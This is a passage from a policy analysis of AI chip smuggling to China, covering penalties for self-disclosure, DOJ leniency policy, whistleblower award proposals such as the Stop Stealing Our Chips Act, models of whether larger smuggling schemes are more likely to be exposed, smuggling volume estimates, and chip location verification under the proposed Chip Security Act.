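When a firm reported its own ordinary violation, BIS used to calculate the penalty from half the value of the transaction, capped at $125,000. A 2024 rule removed the cap, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The 27 servers in the Earthmade case were priced at $7.6 million. Half of that is $3.8 million, about 30 times the old cap. A firm is still better off disclosing a violation than getting caught, but it can now lose more by disclosing than it could under the cap.

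The penalty for a company that discloses its own violations is hard to predict. Exyte, an engineering firm, disclosed and paid $1.5 million on transactions worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Long (2026), in *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?*, lists a $500,000 penalty for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which had also disclosed. GlobalFoundries's shipments were worth about $17.1 million, so it paid around 3 percent of their value, while Exyte paid more than half the value of its transactions.

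Long contrasts the firms that disclosed violations with one that did not and paid about $252.5 million. This probably exaggerates the benefit of disclosure. The maximum legal penalty is $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, so the undisclosed violations must have involved far larger sales. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Rep. Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise these figures to $1.2 million and four times the value. This would increase S for everyone but frighten firms with assets more than front companies with none.

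#### The Justice Department's policy

The policy for criminal cases became more generous in March 2026. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* explains that prosecutors will now generally decline to charge a firm that discloses an export crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Under the previous policy, such a firm could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the firm meets certain conditions.

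A firm that gets a declination must still give up its profits from the crime. One that does not qualify, perhaps because the misconduct was serious or the report came too late to be voluntary, can usually still get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 percent lower. So a second or third firm to report can still benefit. This helps investigators gather evidence, but it reduces the fear of being second, which drives firms to race to report in antitrust cases.

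The firm also has to report to the right agency. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that reports to regulators will generally not earn credit, although prosecutors may accept one made in good faith. A firm that suspects a crime should probably tell both BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division, which asked on 30 March to receive such disclosures directly.

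The DOJ's corporate enforcement policy applies only to companies, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, so the owner of a small reseller who disclosed a chip diversion might save his company but still go to prison. Antitrust immunity can also cover executives who confess with their firm, so the people deciding whether to report can protect themselves too.

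### Firms that escaped prosecution by disclosing

MilliporeSigma, the biochemicals supplier in the Florida case, told the Justice Department about its employee's fraud a week after hiring outside lawyers to investigate, before it knew the full extent. In May 2024 prosecutors declined to charge the company, the first such decision under the National Security Division's policy. The customer and the employee who had helped him pleaded guilty.

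In April 2025 prosecutors declined to charge the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit that managed software sales for NASA. Its employee Jonathan Soong had secretly sold flight-control software to Beihang University in Beijing, which was on the Entity List. The association disclosed the crime and cooperated. Soong received 20 months in prison.

In a third case, the investment firm White Deer bought the chemical company Unicat, discovered that it had been selling to Iran and other sanctioned countries, and disclosed the sales. In June 2025 prosecutors declined to charge White Deer and gave Unicat a non-prosecution agreement, under which it forfeited about $3.3 million. Unicat's former chief executive pleaded guilty.

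None of these cases involved AI chips, and none was a defection. Each firm had honest managers who could report, on its behalf, a crime someone else had committed, and for them L was close to zero. Nvidia and Super Micro are in a similar position if their leaders did not know about a diversion. At ALX and Janford Realtor, prosecutors have charged the people who had the authority to disclose.

### Awards for individuals

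There is some evidence that money persuades employees to speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where informants can share in what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare frauds may be easier for employees to spot, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study also shows how large c can be. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

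BIS has no award programme of its own, and the existing ones mostly miss AI chips:

- The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, can pay informants 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million for breaches of bank-reporting and sanctions laws. ECRA is not among those laws. A chip case would normally have to involve one of the others as well, such as a bank that ignored suspicious payments.
- The Justice Department's Criminal Division launched a three-year pilot in August 2024 that pays awards out of forfeited money. It later added sanctions offences and customs fraud to the list of eligible crimes but did not name export-control offences. It excludes people who played a meaningful part in the crime.
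- A $25 million Justice Department programme announced in October 2026 covers healthcare offences and fraud on government programmes, according to Viviani (2026), in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*. It pays up to $30,000 for a tip, as Superville (2026), in *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program*, reports. By 财经杂志's figures, dealers in Shenzhen that month were asking roughly $2 million more for one B300 server than its American factory price.

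So R is zero for most people who know about a chip diversion. L is uncertain. In 2024 the Criminal Division began offering non-prosecution agreements to participants who report certain corporate crimes, but it did not include export violations, so a participant in a chip diversion has to hire a lawyer and negotiate. The lawyer can describe the evidence to prosecutors before naming the client, but prosecutors don't have to offer anything. Sun, the fixer in the Super Micro case, won't know what he gained by cooperating until a judge sentences him.

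### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before Congress, would fill part of the gap by having BIS pay people who report export violations. It is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*.

The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In June, Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate bill as pending in the House, and it does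 not appear to have become law since. In July, lawmakers moved to attach three chip and export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), but the whistleblower bill does not seem to have been among them.

Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces the text that the Senate passed. Its main terms are:

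- An award is 10 to 30 percent of the fine that the government actually collects. Joint informants split it equally.
- Foreigners are eligible. People who are personally on the Entity List or certain other blacklists are not.
- The information must be new to BIS, and the informant must offer it before any official asks.
- Informants can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but may have to identify themselves to be paid. To qualify for an award they must submit the information under penalty of perjury.
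- BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and must open an investigation if it is.
- An employer that retaliates can be sued for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

The House version would pay only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate text has no such threshold.

Awards are based on collected fines, but the smugglers in these cases often work through shell companies with few assets, so BIS might impose a large fine on one and collect nothing. BIS would be more likely to collect from a manufacturer that had sold the servers, and it can fine a deceived exporter without proving that the exporter knew about the smuggling. An informant's award might therefore depend on whether the government also fines one of the smugglers' victims. The bill mentions forfeited property as a reason for the programme,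 but its award formula includes only fines.

The bill is also unclear about how it would treat participants. It doesn't promise them immunity or expressly exclude them, but it bars awards for information obtained by "any means that violates Federal or State criminal law". The clause may be aimed at people who hack or steal documents, but a sceptical official could apply it to a smuggler who knows the route because he organised it. A participant would need to know whether the clause applied to him before he confessed.

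The requirement to come forward without being asked would exclude some people who have already helped. The employee in Virginia who gave agents the A100 labels he had cut off would probably get nothing, because they had approached him first. An employee at Megaspeed could still qualify, since BIS has listed the company but not its staff.

The bill also disqualifies people who learned of the violation through certain audit or compliance jobs, unless they had good reason to think that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm or that the firm was obstructing an investigation. They also qualify if they wait 120 days after raising the matter internally before they report. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks, so an auditor who waited 120 days would have reported much too late to stop the shipments.

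### Offers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan

Anyone in Asia can send BIS a tip, but a participant who lives in Singapore has a more immediate reason to care what Singapore's police will do.

Singapore has no general law that protects or pays informants, though its competition authority offers up to S$120,000 for information about cartels. Companies, but not individuals, can sometimes negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets certain conditions. The law relies more on requiring people to report. Anyone who comes across suspected proceeds of crime in the course of work must report them or risk up to three years in prison. An accountant who thought that Aperia had obtained its servers by fraud might therefore have been safer reporting the payments than ignoring them.

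Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010 keeps an informant's identity confidential, forbids retaliation and allows agencies to pay a reward. Agencies must withdraw protection from an informant who took part in the misconduct, though amendments passed in 2025 appear to relax this rule when doing so is in the public interest. The Act covers only conduct that is an offence or a disciplinary matter in Malaysia, so reports about chip exports became much easier to bring under it when the country introduced its permit rule in July 2025.

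Thailand offers a clearer reward. Under its 2017 customs law, an informant in a smuggling case can receive 20 percent of the proceeds, up to 5 million baht (roughly $150,000). The reward applies only if the smugglers broke Thai customs law, for instance by lying in a declaration. If they exported the servers with accurate papers, they may have broken only American law, in which case the informant would get nothing.

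Taiwan offers the best terms to a guilty participant. Article 62 of its criminal code allows courts to reduce the sentence of an offender who surrenders before the authorities discover the crime. Lu of Albatron could have asked for this reduction if he had confessed as soon as he knew about the diversion. A whistleblower law that took effect there in July 2025 would not have helped the Super Micro sales managers, because it covers only government bodies and state-controlled firms.

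None of the four jurisdictions promises immunity to the first participant who reports a chip diversion. Prosecutors in all four can be lenient, but a participant such as a bookkeeper can't predict how lenient they will be before deciding whether to report.

### Five roles

The table applies the formula to five people. The amounts, in millions of dollars, are invented, and R is zero. The last column gives the award at which someone who fully trusts his partners would find reporting as attractive as staying in.

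| Role | G | S | q | L | c | Reporting wins if h is above | Award needed if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller in the United States | 5 | 20 | 0.10 | 5 | 2 | 56% | 10 |
| Forwarder in Malaysia | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Front-company officer in Singapore | 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | Never | 10 |
| Manufacturer's employee | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 6% | 0.5 |
| Broker in China | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | Never | 1.0 |

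The reseller faces up to 20 years in prison for each violation, but he can't count on a small L if he reports, because he is the person prosecutors most want to convict. A firm promise from the government would make a large difference. If it cut L from 5 to 1, he would report once h passed 33 percent. Tommy Shad English allegedly wanted written assurance from his partners in the thwarted Thailand scheme, and he might have preferred a government guarantee.

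The forwarder earns little from the diversion, but his other customers may not want a forwarder who reports customers. He can also turn down the next job, an option the formula leaves out. If he hasn't shipped anything yet, he loses only the fee by refusing and risks no penalty. Many honest or nervous forwarders probably do this, and the smugglers then hire someone else.

On these figures, the front-company officer does better by staying silent, even if he is certain that a partner will talk. He loses 5 if he keeps the profits and takes the full penalty, and 6 if he confesses. Even with L cut to 1, he would have to think betrayal about two-thirds likely before reporting became the better choice, because he earns so much. A nominee director on a small fee has more reason to report, because he gives up almost nothing by doing so and may have little to confess if he has only lent his name.

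The manufacturer's employee has just found out about the diversion, as Wang did at Super Micro in the Keelung case, and can either ask for a share or tell the compliance team. He has done nothing wrong yet, so L is zero, and even a slight fear of exposure should be enough to make him report. Once he has taken money, reporting means confessing to a crime. If that raises L to 3, h must exceed 39 percent before reporting is the better choice for him. It is therefore best to reach such an employee very early, and he has to know in advance whom to call.

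The broker in China has almost no reason to fear an American court, so leniency is useless to him. His G of $50,000 is what Zhou in Shenzhen would have earned on ten servers at 5,000 USDT each. If the broker reports, he loses his trade and perhaps much more, since Chinese law forbids people in China to help foreign criminal investigations without official approval. Only a reward could change his choice, and he would have to trust a foreign government to pay it and keep his name secret.

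If BIS collected the maximum fine of $15.2 million on a $7.6 million order, the award under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would be between $1.5 million and $4.6 million. That would be enough to make reporting worthwhile for the employee, the forwarder and the broker, but the reseller and the front-company officer would also need a lower L. In this example, the bill works best on people at the edges of a scheme, whose evidence may cover only one leg of the route.

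### Objections to paying and forgiving informants

Rewards could attract false reports. A server dealer might falsely accuse a rival to delay his shipments, and BIS could waste months investigating front companies that don't exist. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, argue that larger rewards need heavier penalties for lying and courts that are good at telling true reports from false ones. The Senate bill offers some protection through its perjury rule, a power to ban people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible, and awards that depend on a collected fine. But a malicious rival may not care about the award. Anonymous reports would still be worth accepting if they contained something BIS could check, such as serial numbers or, as in the Thailand case, screenshots of emails.

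Some people object to paying criminals at all. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, helped Americans hide money from the tax authorities, then exposed the practice. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million. The case looks unjust both because he profited from a crime he had helped commit and because his imprisonment could discourage other bankers from reporting. Lawmakers can forgive participants without letting them profit by giving them a low L and no R. They can also reduce an organiser's award, as courts can under the False Claims Act, the American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. A participant might also let a scheme grow to collect a share of a bigger fine. Under the Senate bill, officials must consider timeliness when they set an award, and the rule that information must be new gives a participant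 reason to hurry if he thinks someone else might report.

Whether leniency can start a race to report is less clear in a trade of one-off deals. Cartel members meet for years and have to keep trusting one another, while a reseller may ship one load and never speak to the broker again. Once he has been paid, he no longer has to keep quiet to earn his profit. Setting G to zero in the original example makes staying in worth −2 at h = 0, the same as reporting. But if he has to hand over the $3 million when he confesses, reporting falls to −5 and silence is better again. His partners can still betray him long after the deal, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring ECRA charges, and any partner arrested over something else might offer his name. Since he no longer needs their business, c may also be lower. The race is slower than in a cartel, but a credible offer could still start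 it. *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007) found that participants also report in laboratory games that last only one round.

Participants outside American reach are harder to persuade to report. The buyers in China wanted the chips, and their government is unlikely to punish them for getting round American controls. Even a very large S means little to someone who will never face an American court. Some of them do travel, hold money in dollars or have relatives abroad, and an American charge would do them real harm. The United States could also offer visas. It can grant up to 200 a year to people who provide critical information about crimes, and a visa might be worth more than an award to a warehouse worker like Engineer-1, who had entered the country illegally. A clerk in Hong Kong might value one too, but he would have to decide to leave home before he could safely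 use it.

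## Whether more participants make a scheme more likely to fail

Leniency and rewards change the chance that one person will report. The claim that a large scheme is fragile is about what happens when many people each have such a chance. It rests on five premises:

1. Diverting large numbers of chips takes many parties.
2. Several of those parties know where the chips are going.
3. Each of those who know has some chance of reporting, whatever the others do.
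4. A report reaches an authority that can act on it.
5. Exposing a scheme reduces the number of chips reaching China, and does not just move the trade to another network.

If any of these is false, adding participants does little to protect the export controls.

### How many take part, and how many know

Every freight scheme counted so far needed at least about eight parties, so the first premise is true in a sense. But the number of parties hardly depends on the value of the goods. The Tampa scheme needed at least 16 parties and took in less than $4 million in wire transfers, while the Company-1 scheme needed at least 15 and bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. When a large total comes from many small networks instead, a defector from one can't expose the others.

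The second premise is better supported. If the allegations are true, at least three parties knew of the scheme at ALX, nine in the Company-1 case and as many as eleven in Keelung. These figures include buyers in China, who have little reason to report it. Singapore prosecutors haven't alleged that anyone there knew the destination. When knowledge is split between countries, a participant may be able to name only the next buyer.

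### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose n people know about a scheme and each has the same chance p of reporting it. The chance that any one of them stays quiet is 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know (n) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
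| 4 (the number charged in Tampa) | 4% | 18.5% | 34% |
| 9 (those who allegedly knew in the Company-1 case) | 9% | 37% | 61% |
| 11 (the most who allegedly knew in Keelung) | 10% | 43% | 69% |
| 22 (all the parties in Keelung) | 20% | 68% | 90% |

If each knowing party has a 5 percent chance of defecting, a scheme with 22 knowing parties would probably fail. If only three of the 22 know, the chance of a defection is 14 percent, lower than in a four-person scheme where everyone knows. Counting everyone who handled the goods therefore greatly exaggerates the risk to the smugglers.

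The values of p are invented. Nobody has measured p for chip smugglers, and it can't be estimated from the cases described so far, because investigators found almost all of those schemes.

#### Why the decisions are not independent

People who smuggle together often share reasons to stay quiet. Singapore prosecutors argued that Li Ming, his wife and a nominee shareholder were close enough to collude. If three people like that would either all keep the secret or all go to the police, they add no more risk of exposure than one person would.

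Shared profit can turn a possible informant into a partner, as it allegedly did with the sales manager Wang in Keelung.

Brokers are easy to replace. A broker who dislikes a deal can walk away, and someone less scrupulous takes his place, so the people left in the scheme are less likely to report it than the people the organisers first approached. But everyone who walked away knows something about the scheme, so turnover slowly adds witnesses.

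When participants' loyalties are linked, large schemes are less fragile than their size suggests. Suppose that nobody in half of all schemes would ever report, and that each person in the other half has a 10 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 5 percent, but the chance that someone reports a scheme with 22 knowing parties falls from 68 to 45 percent, and adding participants could never raise it above 50 percent. With four knowing parties, the chance falls only from 18.5 to 17 percent.

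Participants who fear the same organiser will tend to stay quiet together. But each new participant is also one more person who might confess first, and under the payoff formula in the previous section, fear of that can be enough to make someone report. In that case p rises with n, and a large scheme is even more fragile than the simple formula implies. This is probably the best argument for the fragility claim, but it depends on participants believing in an offer of leniency, and American law makes no firm offer to individuals who report a chip diversion.

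### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from research on conspiracy theories. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) examines whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could have stayed secret. Its model assumes that a leak by any conspirator, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole conspiracy. If N people each have a yearly chance p of leaking, the rate of exposure per year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as above. The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

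Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by then:

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme involved up to 30,000 people and lasted about six years. This gives p of about 4 in a million, the lowest of the three.
- In the Tuskegee study, health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Up to 6,700 people and 25 years give almost the same figure.
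- Misleading forensic work at the FBI involved up to 500 people for six years and gives about 245 in a million.

At the lowest value, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure, and 125 people could keep one for a century.

The model predicts that a group as small as a smuggling ring will probably keep its secret, though people usually cite it to show that big conspiracies get exposed. If 22 people all knew about a diversion, the chance that any of them would expose it within two years would be 0.02 percent at the lowest p and about 1 percent at the highest. The 5 percent chance per person in the table above, spread over two years, is about a hundred times his highest estimate of p.

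This doesn't prove that smugglers won't expose one another. Grimes chose cautious figures that favour the conspirators, and he notes that some fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, were exposed quickly. Smugglers may also be less loyal than civil servants. But the claim that twenty smugglers are too many to keep a secret needs other evidence.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the original paper, fixed the equations for groups whose size changes. In the original version, the probability that a one-off plot had already come to light could fall as its members died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. In the corrected version it never falls. The conclusions for groups of constant size did not change.

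#### The criticism

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that the model can't support its conclusion. The model's three examples are all secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many similar secrets were kept. The model also counts everyone who worked at an institution as a participant, although few of them may have known the secret. For the moon landing, it counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak.

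Leaving out successful secrets makes the estimate of p too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the estimate from that case would be about a hundred times higher. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the model leaves the true value of p very uncertain.

Hagen takes a further objection, more relevant to smuggling, from the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen notes that all three were still insiders at the institutions concerned, which makes them closer to a Super Micro employee who discovers a diversion than to a broker who defects. So p in the model mostly measures the chance that a colleague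 finds out and objects, which is a reason to study the honest staff of suppliers as well as the smugglers.

Hagen also argues that one leak is not enough. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the National Security Agency's access to the company's data, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents seven years later. The anonymous email about Tommy Shad English's servers included screenshots, but prosecutors took two years to charge anyone.

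Even if a leak is inevitable, it may come too late to stop the scheme. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that a conspiracy succeeds if the secret lasts until the conspirators have what they want. A smuggler needs it to last until the servers arrive and the buyer pays. Exposure after that can lead to the smuggler's punishment, but it won't bring back the chips.

### Whether a report leads to action

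BIS is small for the work it has to do. In mid-2025 its annual budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Congress settled on about $235 million for 2026. Around 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 employees to deal with every controlled product, from machine tools to firearms. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. It may have hired more staff since.

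CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three cases reported by the press made about $140 million in profit, compared with the roughly $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls.

The known cases give a rough idea of how quickly authorities react:

| Case | First known warning | First known action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, New Jersey goods | Information about pallets of GPUs, about 10 May 2025 | BIS removed the goods on 13 May | 3 days |
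| Singapore servers | Anonymous tip; police opened an investigation in February 2025 | Raids on 26 February | Probably weeks |
| Company-1 | Super Micro's own audit, October 2024 | BIS hold, August 2025 | 10 months |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring, 2024 | Request for Nvidia's sales records, May 2025 | 5 to 17 months |
| Thwarted Thailand scheme | Email to BIS, early 2024 | Border officers took Kelly's phone, February 2026 | About 2 years |

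The table can exaggerate the delays. BIS may not have known about Super Micro's doubts in October 2024, and it may have taken steps in the Thailand case that nobody has made public. Agents also had less reason to hurry there, because Super Micro had already refunded English's money.

Still, the pattern makes sense. Agents acted within days when someone told them where to find goods in the United States. A report about servers in Malaysia is less useful to BIS, which can't seize them there and has to persuade another government to look. The most valuable informant is therefore somebody who knows about a shipment before it leaves, such as a warehouse manager, who may know little about the rest of the scheme.

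Suppliers can also act quickly. Super Micro put English's order on hold within weeks of first questioning it. A clerk who wants to stop a shipment might do better to call the manufacturer first, unless the person who answers is part of the scheme, as alleged in the New York and Keelung cases.

Another weakness of inspections abroad is that smugglers often know about them in advance. Allen's written testimony to a House committee quotes a report by The Information about smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, and attached them to other machines. An inspection could therefore seem to disprove a correct tip about missing servers.

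CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes allowing only approved logistics firms to handle the chips, requiring those firms to report to BIS, and using digital waybills to make shipping papers harder to fake. This would give forwarders a reason to look for signs of smuggling that they now have an incentive to ignore. It would also send more reports to BIS, which can't quickly follow up on the ones it already gets.

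### How many chips get through

Whether exposure reduces chip smuggling depends on how much smuggling there is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that it happens. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. Estimates of how many are smuggled vary enormously.

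CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. For 2024, its 2025 report estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers ran many simulations, with different assumptions, of two routes: shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies acting as fronts and buying large volumes from server makers. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

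*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are counted by computing power, so a B200 counts as more than one H100 and an A100 as less. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The figure combines two estimates. One starts with alleged diversions and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles.

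Epoch AI also reports a projection for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. In numbers of chips, the estimates compare as follows:

| Year | Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CNAS (2023) | None given | Hundreds to low thousands |
| 2024 | CNAS | About 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
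| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The medians for each year are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk built its projection on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS. If sellers in China exaggerate their stock, all three estimates are probably too high.

The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody notices. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The one-quarter figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

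#### Compared with the prosecuted cases

The alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Company-1 accounts for half of this, and Megaspeed, which no prosecutor has charged, accounts for most of the rest. The listed cases that led to criminal charges total about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 24 percent of Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling.

That share counts everything Company-1 bought. The only amount prosecutors have said reached China is $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the purchases. Counting only that fifth lowers the total for the charged cases to about 48,000 H100-equivalents and the share to 7 percent. Earthmade, charged after Epoch published, would add about one percentage point if its roughly 1,000 servers each held eight H100s.

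A count by value gives a similar result. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) counts 11 people charged and about $974 million across four American cases since November 2025. At $280,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would buy about 28,000 chips, or 6 percent of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. This is only a rough check, because the dollar total mixes completed exports, attempted exports and bank transfers.

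By these figures, between a sixteenth and a quarter of the trade has led to criminal charges. The comparison is partly circular because Epoch's total depends on its guess about detection. But Epoch's count of sellers in China, which doesn't use that guess, gives an even higher total.

### Whether the trade moves

Smugglers change routes, as the Houston network did after the Atlanta seizure. It is harder to establish whether other networks replace one that the authorities shut down.

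Smuggling apparently rose in 2025 despite enforcement. Singapore arrested nine people that February and Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July, but both estimates for 2025 are well above those for 2024. Demand explains some of the rise. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers then brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. Smuggling might have risen further without the arrests.

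Prices are the best evidence that the crackdown of 2026 reduced supply. The Shenzhen price of a B300 server rose from about 6 million yuan in April to 17 million in October, which should not have happened if new networks had quickly replaced the old ones. But rising demand could also have pushed the price up, and the figures are dealers' quotes rather than sale prices. Higher prices attract new smugglers, so some of the lost supply may return. None of these estimates covers 2026, when most of the large cases became public.

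How much exposing a scheme reduces smuggling depends largely on how concentrated the trade is. If Company-1 sent everything it bought to China, it supplied about a fifth of all the smuggled computing power in Epoch's median estimate. Few firms could replace it, because it took years to build its record as one of Super Micro's best customers. A small reseller with two partners is much easier to replace. Exposure therefore probably does the most good against the largest schemes, while small ones can carry on much as before.

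Some Chinese companies that can't buy smuggled servers may also rent servers in Malaysia instead, which is lawful below the new threshold. Epoch's estimates don't include this renting.

### Chips that report their own location

Some people think the authorities shouldn't rely on informants at all. If the authorities could verify a chip's location, they would notice a diversion even if no participant reported it. In 2025, CNAS recommended both location verification and rewards for informants.

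#### How a location check works

In the usual design, a computer at a known place sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

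A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply by cable takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in a Malaysian data centre just across the strait from Singapore should be able to reply much faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one there.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Indirect internet routes make them less accurate. The checks can still show whether a server is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

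Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines the timing of signals with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all were B200s, they would provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's figures. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no date by which foreign cloud companies must start using the software.

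#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both houses still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

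The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for signals from the chips, inspections of data centres or statements by companies.

Signals from the chips are the only option that wouldn't rely on people being honest. A company's statement that its chips are in Malaysia is much like the end-user statements that smugglers already fake, and inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly counted dummies instead of real hardware. If the Commerce Department chose company statements or inspections, the act might add paperwork without closing the gap.

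#### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review that they said "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. But it now requires some customers to use location software, so it would have trouble arguing that checks are impossible.

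Nvidia's security objection is stronger. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, so it also needed to reassure customers. The argument is strongest against a switch that can disable a chip remotely. A chip that only responds to a timed query gives an attacker less to exploit, although the software could still have flaws and would reveal where customers keep their machines.

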